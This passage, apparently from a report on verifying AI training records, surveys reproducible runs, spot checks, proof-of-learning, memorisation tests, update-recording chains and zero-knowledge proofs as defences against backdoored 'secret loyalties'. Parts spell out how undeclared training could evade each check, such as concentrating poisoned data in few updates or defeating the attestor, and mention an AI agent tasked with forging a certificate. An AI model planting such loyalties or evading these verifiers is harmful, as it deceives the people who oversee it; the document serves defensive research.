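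Software developers can explain and document the differences between two copies of a program instead of removing them, an approach that *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls accountable builds. This works when a reader can recognise a difference as harmless, as with a date stamp. Nobody can explain billions of small differences between weights one by one. The rounding logs come closest, because they account for the differences during training.

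An approximate re-run still gives the verifier a second model trained only on the declared data. If the released assistant ranks the conglomerate first 45% of the time and several retrained ones do so about 33% of the time, the developer needs to explain the difference. However, the verifier has to ask about bids to notice it, so it still has to guess what activates a hidden loyalty.

### What fully open projects have shown

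The developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia have released their models' weights, training data and training recipes, which lets outsiders train similar models. But Donaghy and colleagues say none of these projects is exactly reproducible, so nobody can rule out that the released weights came from slightly different data.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn built OPEN-1B to close that gap. They pre-trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which took 27.8 days of computing. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 updates and a hash for every update. Anyone can replay an update on one ordinary machine and check whether its hash matches the published one, even though 48 GPUs originally shared the work.

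The run also showed that training can remain repeatable despite engineering problems. Training stopped and restarted several times, so the team completed it in seven segments. After each restart, they repeated some updates from the previous segment and compared hashes to check that nothing had changed.

Making the training run repeatable lowered OPEN-1B's quality. On six machines with eight GPUs each, the reproducible software was about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, so the team could use only a tenth as much training data as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten benchmarks, against OLMo's 61.5. Some of the slowness should be avoidable. For example, computing the hashes took about six seconds per update, and the team expects to remove nearly all of that.

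Two limits matter more for secret loyalties. The released model has only been through pre-training, so the project hasn't shown that anyone can exactly repeat the human ratings and reinforcement learning that shape a commercial assistant. Auditors also rely on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, to replay the updates, so they are in much the same position as software verifiers who share a compiler. An independent library that followed the same rounding rules would make the audit more convincing.

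### Who could repeat a frontier run

Repeating all of OPEN-1B would take about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $96,000, which a university or a charity could pay.

Training a model at California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 70 million H100 GPU-hours, or 32,000 GPUs working for three months. This assumes that each H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second and that well-optimised training uses 40% of that. At the same assumed price, the run would cost about $210 million, or more than $1 billion if the reproducible software were five times slower. The original run would have to use that software too, so the developer and the verifier would both pay the extra cost. This would be considerably smaller if Rhyner and colleagues' much lower overhead holds for complete training runs.

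Few organisations other than rival developers, large cloud companies and some governments have that much computing power, and a developer is unlikely to give a rival its training data and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a less demanding version, in which countries re-run only part of each other's declared work. Even that would need a data centre that every party trusted not to leak anything, which the paper calls "a tall order".

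The developer could have a second team of its own repeat the run from the approved files. That would be a strong check on a rogue engineer who had swapped the weights or trained on extra data, provided the engineer had no access to the second run. It wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected the chief executive, since both teams work for him. Repeating the run would also occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months to produce a model the company already has, so even a willing developer would probably repeat only selected parts.

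## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

A verifier who can't afford to repeat a whole training run can repeat randomly chosen parts of it. The developer supplies checkpoints from throughout the run, and the verifier trains from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data. If the resulting weights don't match the recorded ones, the record is false. This check may cost a hundredth as much as the original training, but it misses any undeclared training that falls outside the sample.

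### How a spot check works

Suppose a company trains a model for 100,000 updates and saves a checkpoint after every 1,000. That divides the run into 100 segments, which a verifier can check in five steps:

1. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its data, the order of the data, the code, the settings and the random seeds.
2. During training, it publishes a hash of each checkpoint.
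3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random, so the company can't know in advance which parts of the record have to be true.
4. The company hands over the data and both checkpoints for each chosen segment, and the verifier compares them with the published values.
5. The verifier carries out the segment's 1,000 updates and compares the resulting weights with the closing checkpoint. They should match exactly if the training is repeatable, and closely if it isn't.

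The verifier also has to check both ends of the record. The first checkpoint should contain the random numbers that the declared seed generates, because otherwise the company could have started from a model that was already loyal. The last checkpoint should have the same hash as the released model, because otherwise somebody could have trained the model further after the record ended.

Each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, so any undeclared training has to happen inside a segment. An engineer might secretly add the 5,000 procurement conversations to segment 62. The recorded checkpoint at the end of that segment would differ from the one the declared data produces, but the verifier would find out only by re-running segment 62. Re-running five segments takes about 5% as much compute as the original training and has a 5% chance of including segment 62.

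### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for disputes over who owns a model. Unlike a thief who copied only the final weights, whoever trained the model has the intermediate checkpoints and knows which data led from each one to the next. The owner's proof therefore lists the weights reached during training, the data points used to reach them, signatures of those data points, and other information such as the training settings. One design goal was for checking a proof to take less computing than producing it.

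Two years later, in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a different use for the method, in which a public trust would license training data to AI companies and check that they trained on nothing else. Someone looking for a planted loyalty needs the same assurance. In the original method, the verifier re-ran the segments in which the weights had changed most, but Chan and colleagues noted that no known way of choosing segments came with a formal guarantee of security. They also expected the computing to be expensive for a trust that had to check several developers.

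Researchers soon showed that they could forge records that passed the early schemes' checks.

Forgery is a bigger problem when the suspect is the developer. A thief in an ownership dispute doesn't have the real training record, but a developer with something to hide does, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to fabricate a second one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, defined this harder problem as "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", in which the developer has to show that the record it handed over is the original.

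In part of Shavit's proposal, the chips' built-in software would pause at random moments, hash the part of the model held in memory and store the hash for inspectors. The developer would commit to its data and settings before training, when it couldn't know what the weights would be at those moments. Later it would have to produce a training record that led to weights that match the stored hashes. Shavit also suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger couldn't prepare for all of them. He left finding a secure and efficient protocol to future research.

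To protect trade secrets, the developer would at first disclose only hashes. It would supply the data and weights inside a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The cluster needs to reproduce only small parts of a run. Such a cluster might be easier for a domestic regulator to arrange than for the rival countries that Scher and Thiergart considered.

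Storing checkpoints adds to the cost. Shavit estimated that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, so 100 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each would fill a petabyte. He thought developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase, and that a strict scheme might do little good if developers refused it.

A related method is to account for every hour of chip time. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that keep a registry of what their chips do and use it to show that too few hours are left over for a large secret run. This is much less useful against a planted loyalty, which takes very little computing to train. For example, 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each contain 60 million tokens. Training a model with a trillion weights on them once would take about 250 GPU-hours, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.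 A run at California's threshold would take about 70 million GPU-hours. A verifier therefore has to check what happened inside the declared run.

### Using a model's memory of recent data

Re-running segments takes a lot of computation, so a verifier would like a test that covers all of them with less. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one based on the way models briefly overfit, or become unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on. The paper combines this test with a rule that makes a false record harder to construct.

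The rule takes the choice of random seed largely out of the developer's hands. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together with a number $r$ of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,H(d_2)\cdots H(d_a)\,r\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples and $s$ is the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Deleting a comma from one example changes the seed, the starting weights and the whole order. A developer that trained on one dataset and declared another would have to explain why its checkpoints match an order that the declared dataset doesn't generate. The number $r$ lets an honest developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. A dishonest developer could also try many values of $r$, but each gives an unrelated order, so it could only guess.

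The verifier then needs to confirm that the checkpoints really do match the declared order. With $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the model's error, Choi and colleagues measure how well a model has memorised an example $d$ by

$$M(d,\theta) = \text{average } L \text{ on unseen text} - L(d;\theta)$$

If the model's average error on unseen articles is 3.2 and its error on one article is 2.9, the memorisation of that article is 0.3. Memorisation jumps when the model trains on the article and then slowly falls, so an article from segment 40 should show its largest jump at the checkpoint that ends segment 40.

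To test a segment, the verifier samples the examples declared for it and compares each one's jump with the median jump for examples from the whole run. If the developer had used a different part of the data in that segment, each example would have an even chance of exceeding the median. Out of 100 examples, 70 or more would exceed it by luck only about once in 25,000 tries.

A similar comparison shows how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold that only 10% of unseen text falls below. Skipped examples behave like unseen text, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of a segment's declared examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them.

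These tests need only the model's error on a sample of examples, which takes about a third as much computation as an update. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The segments to re-run are those that fail, those in which the weights moved unusually far, and a few chosen at random.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 language model, which they trained for 18,000 updates, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The memory effect was clearer in the larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller. Attackers have a reason to insert a backdoor at that stage, because later training on clean data can weaken one inserted earlier.

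The seed rule also requires the developer to have all the data before training starts, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover that part of post-training.

### Why proof of use is not proof that nothing was added

A verifier can run memory tests only on examples that it has. If a developer trains a model on the declared data and also on some undeclared data, the model can still pass every test of whether it trained on the declared data. To find any memory of the undeclared data, the verifier would need a sample of it, and the developer hasn't disclosed that it exists.

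Choi and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2. They chose one of its 18 training segments and added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub. The memory test showed no difference in either case. But the additions made the weights change more than usual in that segment, which would lead a verifier to re-run it, and the re-run exposed the mismatch.

A developer could try to avoid that warning by leaving out some declared examples to make room for undeclared ones. The test for skipped data makes this harder, so the tests are stronger together.

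But the additions in the experiment were large. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was roughly 25 million. The 5,000 procurement conversations would be about 5 million tokens, or 1% of a segment, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would be less than 0.1%. Choi and colleagues present their protocol as an opening proposal, not a proven defence. They accept that it doesn't detect small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It would also miss small direct changes to the weights.

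Proof that a model was trained on its declared data helps against some kinds of deception, such as a company claiming safety training that it skipped. A planted loyalty, however, could come from other data the model trained on, and only re-running the right updates can show whether there was any.

### Tests of whether two models are related

In 2025, two teams developed statistical tests of a model's ancestry. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a developer who suspects that someone else's model, or a piece of text, comes from the developer's own model. The test looks for traces that the order of training leaves in a model's memory, so the developer needs its own training data and a record of the order.

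*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models are independent, meaning that they were trained from separate random starting weights. Two companies' models might look related only because both were trained on similar web pages. To check for this error, the team trained two models on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. None of the tests wrongly linked the models at any of four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens of training.

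A verifier could use such tests to catch a company that releases a completely different model from the one in its training record. The tests could also help show that a model supposedly trained from scratch began as a copy of another, which would matter if the other model was known to favour somebody.

These tests can't expose a smaller change. If an engineer trains the recorded model a little further on the procurement conversations, the altered model still descends from the recorded one, and the test would correctly find that the two are related.

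### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address additions more directly. Their software records every update and re-runs a random share of the updates during training. Their main purpose is to make machine learning research more trustworthy, and they run a public leaderboard where teams can post certified training runs. But the same system could show that nobody secretly added examples to a commercial model's training data.

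Saving the full weights after every update would take far too much storage. Each record instead contains much shorter fingerprints:

- a sketch, or compressed summary, of the weights before and after the update
- a hash of the optimiser state before and after, which is the set of running averages that many training methods carry from one update to the next
- hashes of the batch of data
- whether the software chose this update for checking, and the result if it did
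- a hash of the previous record, and a signature

The hashes link the records into a chain. If a trainer rewrites record 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in record 501. The software signs each record with a single-use key, so the trainer can't simply sign a new chain. The fingerprints at the end of one update must also match those at the start of the next, which rules out undeclared training between records.

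The system decides at random whether to check an update, and only after the trainer has finished it. The random draw is based on a hash of the previous record together with the new fingerprints. Because the trainer can't know in advance which updates will go unchecked, it can't limit its cheating to those.

To check a chosen update, the software goes back to the starting weights and reruns the declared update program on the declared data. It then compares the sketch of the weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly selected weight with what the trainer submitted. The program is a sealed copy of the training step, and the system measures its size because a large enough program could contain hidden training data.

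All this happens on the trainer's own machines. In proof-of-learning, a verifier needs hardware that can train the model. Liu and Sharma's verifier only needs to read the finished chain and check that its parts agree, which a single core of an ordinary processor can do. This shifts most of the computation to the trainer, but the verifier has to trust software running on a computer controlled by the trainer, who is the suspect.

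### How the weight sketch works

Liu and Sharma build the sketch from random combinations of the weights. As a tiny example, take three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and keep only the total

$$0.6a + 0.64b + 0.48c$$

Changing one weight always changes the total, so a trainer who wanted to keep the total the same would have to change at least two weights so that their effects cancel. With two such totals, the trainer would have to change all three weights.

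In general, if $w$ is a row of $n$ weights and $Q$ is a fixed random matrix with $n$ rows and $\ell$ columns, the sketch records a hash of the $\ell$ numbers in $wQ$. A change $\delta$ to the weights does not change the sketch if $\delta Q = 0$. Any $\ell$ rows of a random $Q$ are almost certainly linearly independent, so this is possible only if $\delta$ alters at least $\ell+1$ weights. For example, if $\ell$ is 40 and the row has 4,000 weights, a trainer has to alter at least 41 weights to leave the sketch unchanged. The more weights the trainer alters, the more likely it is that the randomly selected weight is one of them.

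The formal guarantee is nevertheless weak for changes to the weights alone. Ordinary training on undeclared examples also changes the optimiser state, which the software compares in full, so checking such an update is enough to expose it. If a trainer altered only the weights, without changing the sketch, a check would expose the change only if it selected an altered weight. If the software checks a share $p$ of updates, and a hidden change must alter at least a share $g$ of the weights, the proof guarantees only a $p \times g$ chance of detection per update. If both are 1%, that chance is one in 10,000.

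Tests suggest that the sketch does much better than this minimum. Liu and Sharma gave an optimisation program full details of the sketch for a model with 100 million weights. They set the program to change the model's output on some short passages without changing its output on others or altering the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they report. In further tests, the changes that went undetected had almost no effect on the model's output.

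However, they measured that effect on only six artificial inputs. A change that barely affects those inputs could still have a larger effect when the condition that activates a hidden loyalty is present. The experiments also used a small model and one attack method, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Asking whether a text was in the training data

The chain contains a second kind of data hash that lets people ask about particular texts. The system treats the tokens as numbers and hashes every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, where $L$ is a fixed length. For tokens $t_1$ to $t_L$, the hash is

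$$t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + t_L \pmod{P}$$

where $a$ is a fixed number and $P$ is a large prime. Suppose for simplicity that $L = 3$, $a = 10$ and $P = 97$. The tokens 5, 2, 9 give 529, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 97. Moving along by one token, to 2, 9, 4, gives 294 and a remainder of 3. The computer can get each new value from the last one by removing the first token and adding the next, so it can hash a long text quickly.

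Someone with a suspicious document can hash it in the same way and look for matches. An inclusion query checks whether the developer used the document, and an exclusion query checks whether the developer left it out, as it may have promised. If a whistleblower found the 5,000 procurement conversations on an engineer's laptop, an investigator could look them up in the chain without seeing the company's other training data. Choi and colleagues' memory tests can provide evidence that a model trained on a text, but they don't reliably show that it didn't.

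A search that finds nothing is only as reliable as the chain. If the engineer trained on the conversations without declaring them, the conversations won't appear in the chain, and the investigator has to rely on the random checks having caught the undeclared updates.

The investigator also needs the exact wording. Replacing one token in every short stretch of a document would change all its hashes, and a search for a conglomerate's name wouldn't work if the name were shorter than $L$ tokens. The queries therefore help someone who already has a document to ask about, but they can't replace reading the training data, especially when the loyalty comes from examples that the developer declared.

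### Speed and detection in the tests

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights, checking 1% of updates. They split the largest model between two GPUs. Training it took at most 19% longer than usual and needed at most 11% more memory. Most of the extra time was spent copying the optimiser state and writing the records. In a brief trial with a small model, training with and without the system gave identical results on the same hardware.

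If the same overhead applied to the $210 million run at California's threshold, the developer would pay about $40 million extra, much less than a second complete run would cost. But the overhead is far from certain to stay the same, since a frontier run splits its model among thousands of GPUs rather than two. The timing tests also covered only 100 million tokens of training, whereas OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion.

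To measure detection, Liu and Sharma secretly added, removed or replaced training sequences. The system detected these alterations almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' method did worse, particularly at detecting additions. But Liu and Sharma spread the alterations uniformly over the training run, which strongly affects the result.

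### How many undeclared updates can escape

If the software checks each update with probability $p$, and a check always exposes a false update, then $k$ undeclared updates all escape with probability

$$(1-p)^k$$

This is the same calculation as for random tests of a finished model. Those tests may require millions of conversations because the loyalty hardly ever activates. Training the loyalty into the weights, however, may take many updates, and each one gives the checker a chance to catch the attacker.

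| Undeclared updates | Chance that all escape if 1% are checked | Chance that all escape if 10% are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 459 | 1% | Practically zero |

A verifier who checks a random fraction $p$ of the updates has at least a 99% chance of detecting an attack that uses about $4.6/p$ or more undeclared updates. Checking ten times as many updates gives the same chance of detecting an attack that uses about a tenth as many undeclared updates.

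Checking 1% of updates would almost certainly catch an attacker who used undeclared updates to install a narrow loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained. If each update used 16 of their 60,237 conversations, three passes through the data would take about 11,000 updates. Even with 10,000 undeclared updates, the chance of escaping the checks would be less than one in $10^{43}$.

Simpler attacks need fewer updates. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor took fewer than 1,000 training samples. With 16 samples per update and each sample used once, that is at most 63 updates, which would have about a 53% chance of all escaping the check. The translator that softens one contract's penalty clause has a loyalty of this kind, so it might escape the check where a model with a more flexible loyalty wouldn't.

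The chance of escaping detection depends on the number of altered updates, not the number of undeclared examples. If an engineer put one procurement conversation into each of 5,000 updates, the checks would almost certainly find at least one. If the engineer put the same conversations into only 20 updates, 250 in each, the checks would have an 82% chance of missing them all. Liu and Sharma's detection tests spread the alterations across many updates, so their near-certain detection rates don't apply to concentrated ones. It isn't clear that so few updates could teach a model a lasting preference, and a sudden change in the data might attract attention in other ways. A test with concentrated alterations would show how large the risk is.

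Verifiers could check a larger share of updates during post-training, where the dataset is much smaller. Checking 10% of updates there would cut the chance that 20 undeclared updates all go undetected from 82% to 12%, and would take much less computation than checking 10% of the whole run.

The system would still leave a gap for reinforcement learning, because it certifies how data changed the weights but not whether the model wrote the answers it was trained on. Liu and Sharma expect that others could extend it to more kinds of computation, but so far it covers only training.

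The formula also assumes that the trainer gets one attempt. With 100 undeclared updates, a trainer who could discard every failed run would need fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's verifier therefore issues a new random number for each run, counts an abandoned run as a failure, and does not allow a second attempt with the same number. Someone also has to notice if a developer keeps requesting new numbers, especially for fine-tuning, where repeating a run may cost very little.

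### What the verifier has to take on trust

Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the complete starting state and that nothing undeclared is hidden in it. This assumption is easy to satisfy when training starts from scratch, because the verifier can generate the starting weights from the seed. It is much harder to satisfy when a company certifies only its fine-tuning, because the starting state is then a finished model with billions of weights, which an earlier engineer could already have made loyal. A flawless chain for the fine-tuning would not reveal that loyalty. To rule it out, the company would need an unbroken chain through every stage of training, back to the random starting weights.

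Liu and Sharma also rely on software they call the attestor. It runs on the trainer's computer, where it produces the signing keys and confirms that nobody has altered the rest of the system. Its code is obfuscated, or deliberately scrambled, to stop the trainer from extracting the keys or imitating the attestor. A trainer that managed either could write a false chain that passed every check, regardless of the share of updates supposedly replayed. A cryptographic proof that the software ran correctly could remove the need to trust the scrambling, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

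There is little evidence yet about how hard the attestor is to defeat. Liu and Sharma gave a copy of the software to an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say they haven't carried out a full professional security audit, and they don't claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. The attestor also runs in the same program as the trainer's own code, and they describe their protection against interference from that code as "best-effort".

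Testing the attestor for eight hours with one AI agent is far milder than what a developer could do. An engineer acting alone might struggle to break it without colleagues noticing, but a chief executive could give a security team months to study it on the company's own machines. A state could do the same with more people.

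## Proving training without showing the data or the weights

Anyone who re-runs part of a training run needs the data and weights for that part, which developers guard. A rival that copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and a company's choice of data is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so it would let the company keep both private. The verifier also would not have to trust software on the company's machines, such as Liu and Sharma's attestor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that anyone can check such a proof within seconds. But producing one for an AI model takes far more computing than the work it certifies.

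### Proving a single update

Suppose a company wants to prove that one update followed its declared rule. It publishes separate commitments to the weights before the update, the batch of data, and the weights afterwards. It then proves that it knows a batch and two sets of weights that match these commitments, and that applying the update rule to the old weights and the batch gives the new weights.

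The verifier sees the commitments, the rule and the proof, but not the weights or the batch. If an engineer also trained on a procurement conversation that wasn't in the committed batch, applying the rule to that batch would not give the new weights. The company would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an update, shows how a verifier can test a long calculation without repeating it. Suppose the company claims that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, each a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Multiplying them again takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm takes about three million. The checker waits until the company has fixed $C$, picks a random column of numbers $r$, and tests whether

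$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Proof systems for AI models often use a related method called sumcheck. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to a claim about a single value in $n$ rounds of random questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the company opens its commitment at one random point, and it mixes random numbers into its answers to hide everything else. A hash function can supply the questions, so the company can produce the proof alone and publish it.

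This algebra needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round as they go, so $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ can differ slightly even when $C$ is right. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers first, and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. When choosing the better of two answers, the provable version agreed with the ordinary one 93.5% to 99% of the time. A company could avoid the mismatch by training in whole-number arithmetic. Otherwise the verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker could use that tolerance to make a small, well-aimed change to the weights.

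### Folding many proofs into one

A training run may have 100,000 updates, and a verifier would not want to handle a separate proof for each. Suppose one proof links the starting weights to the weights after update 1, and another links those to the weights after update 2. Checking a proof is itself a short calculation, so the company can prove that it checked both and that both passed. This new proof links the starting weights directly to the weights after update 2. By repeatedly combining proofs in pairs, the company can reduce 100,000 proofs to one in 17 rounds.

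As in a spot check, the verifier still has to match the start of the chain to the declared seed and the end to the released model.

A complete chain gives a much stronger guarantee than a spot check because it covers every update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which a passing proof rules out samples from outside the approved data, skipped or reordered updates, changed settings, and breaches of the declared quotas. The proof hides the examples and the gradients. Its guarantee allows for rounding. It also covers only fine-tuning, so the model could have been loyal before the first update.

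Folding shortens the proof, but the company must still prove each update. Folding also leaves the training method exposed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier's software normally encodes the method, which is often a trade secret too.

### A proof of history and a proof of a score

Researchers use "proof of training" for two very different claims. One is about history: that the company correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Kaizen, proves whole updates, including the gradient calculation. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, is also about history. It combines proofs across a model's layers and training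 steps.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use the phrase for a claim about a score. Their system doesn't prove a single update. It works as follows:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses some test texts.
4. The company proves what score the committed weights get on those texts.

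If $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $S$ is the set of texts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the scoring rule, the company proves that the score $v$ satisfies

$$v = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S))$$

The company can't adjust the weights to suit the test, because it commits to them before it sees the texts. But it could have trained the weights on anything, since the equation contains no training data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

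A good score doesn't show whom a model serves, because a loyal model and an honest one can get the same score. Suppose the score is the model's average error in predicting text, and a loyalty activates on one text in a million and raises the error there by 5. The average then rises by 0.000005, which is too little for any realistic limit on the average to catch. For comparison, in earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, training a model on biomedical text cut its error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99.

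An auditor could choose a scoring rule that measures favouritism. The system can compare two sets of texts, such as identical bids that name the conglomerate in one set and a competitor in the other. The proof would guarantee that the result came from the committed weights, whereas in an ordinary test through a website the company could be running a different model. But the auditor would still have to suspect the conglomerate and guess what activates the loyalty, as in Lamerton and Roger's audits.

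A proof could also cover only the final weights, not the training steps that produced them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, propose proving that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This makes most sense for simple models with a single best set of weights. A large language model can fit its data about equally well with many different sets, and a deliberate change can alter the weights only slightly, so closeness would be weak evidence against a loyalty.

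### What proofs cost

Liang and colleagues compare their own system's resource requirements with those of Kaizen and other systems. Xia and colleagues add VeriLoRA, a 2026 system for proving LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the size of zkDL's models. Dashes mark figures that these comparisons don't list.

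| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training updates | Tens of millions | — | — | — |
| Kaizen | One update of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update of a language model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | — | — |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens, and no update | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 seconds |
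| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds | — | Under 0.5 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware with different levels of precision, so the table is only a rough comparison. The times leave out committing to the weights, which took between two and ten minutes for Kaizen, VeriLoRA and the smaller zkLLMPoT models. The zkLLMPoT times are estimates for a whole model, which Liang and colleagues made by timing its main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results.

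Verification is fast wherever the table gives a time, but proving a long training run is slow. At Kaizen's rate, proving 100,000 updates to a model with only 10 million weights would take 2.8 years.

Xia and colleagues report that proving a VeriLoRA update takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At that ratio, proving every update in the $210 million frontier training run at California's threshold would take roughly 70 billion GPU-hours and cost $210 billion. The 32,000 GPUs that trained the model in three months would need 250 years. The true cost would probably be higher, because ordinary training changes all the weights and VeriLoRA proves changes only to a small added set. Peigné and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

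Proving fine-tuning is much more realistic. A run the size of Lamerton and Roger's would take about 11,000 updates of 16 conversations each. At VeriLoRA's slowest rate of 249 seconds per update, proving them all would take one GPU about 32 days and cost roughly $2,300. This assumes that 16 conversations take no longer to prove than the batches in VeriLoRA's tests. A company that fine-tunes an open model for a ministry could probably afford to prove that it used only the data it committed to. The proof wouldn't cover how somebody else had trained the open model.

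### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné and colleagues think that a different design could make zero-knowledge checks affordable for the largest training runs. The company would prove randomly chosen parts of the run and never show the auditor the data or weights. The procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, the company commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. The description stays private, which protects the training method.
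2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every update, and the company publishes the hashes. Devices on the network separately hash the messages between machines, so the company can't simply invent hashes for training that never happened.
3. Once the hashes are final, the auditor reveals which updates and which numbers within them to check.
4. The company re-runs those updates, then proves that the chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared operations.

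The proof would check the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. Because Freivalds' algorithm fails on rounded numbers, the auditor would instead have the company prove individual entries in each result. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of them is at most

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

For a model like Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million, Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one full update would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They suggest ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, at a total cost of about $326,000. The hashing and repeatable arithmetic would also add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

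These figures are low because the company would leave most of the run unproved. Checking only a sample of entries makes each update about 82,000 times cheaper to prove. Even then, proving all 100,000 updates would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, so the auditor has to sample updates as well.

The proposal therefore has the same weakness as other spot checks. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of catching a single carefully targeted update is roughly the share of updates sampled. Proving 1,000 full updates would cost $14 million, and if 20 updates were undeclared, there would still be an 82% chance of missing them all. With only the ten suggested full proofs, that chance would be 99.8%, though some of the smaller checks might catch one.

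The design is better suited to its first intended use, catching companies that understate how much computing they used. If a company trained on twice its declared data, half of its inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding a missing one. The 5,000 procurement conversations would make up only 5 million tokens of a 10-trillion-token dataset, so a 99% chance of finding one of them would take about 9 million checks.

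Peigné and colleagues have not built the full system. They measured the overhead of making training repeatable, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. They calculated the overhead of the proofs from an assumed proving speed, which they say may be optimistic. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. They would start with a model of at least a million weights, and they accept that a fundamental obstacle at that stage would mean redesigning the system.

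They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, so it would be ready in mid-2029 if work had begun when they published. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more cautious. Its preferred plan is to examine the evidence on machines cut off from outside networks, and it treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B, if and when they mature".

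The initial design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Leaving out reinforcement learning matters here because a loyalty could be trained into the model at that stage. To cover reinforcement learning, the company would have to prove that each answer came from the right checkpoint and was scored by the declared method.

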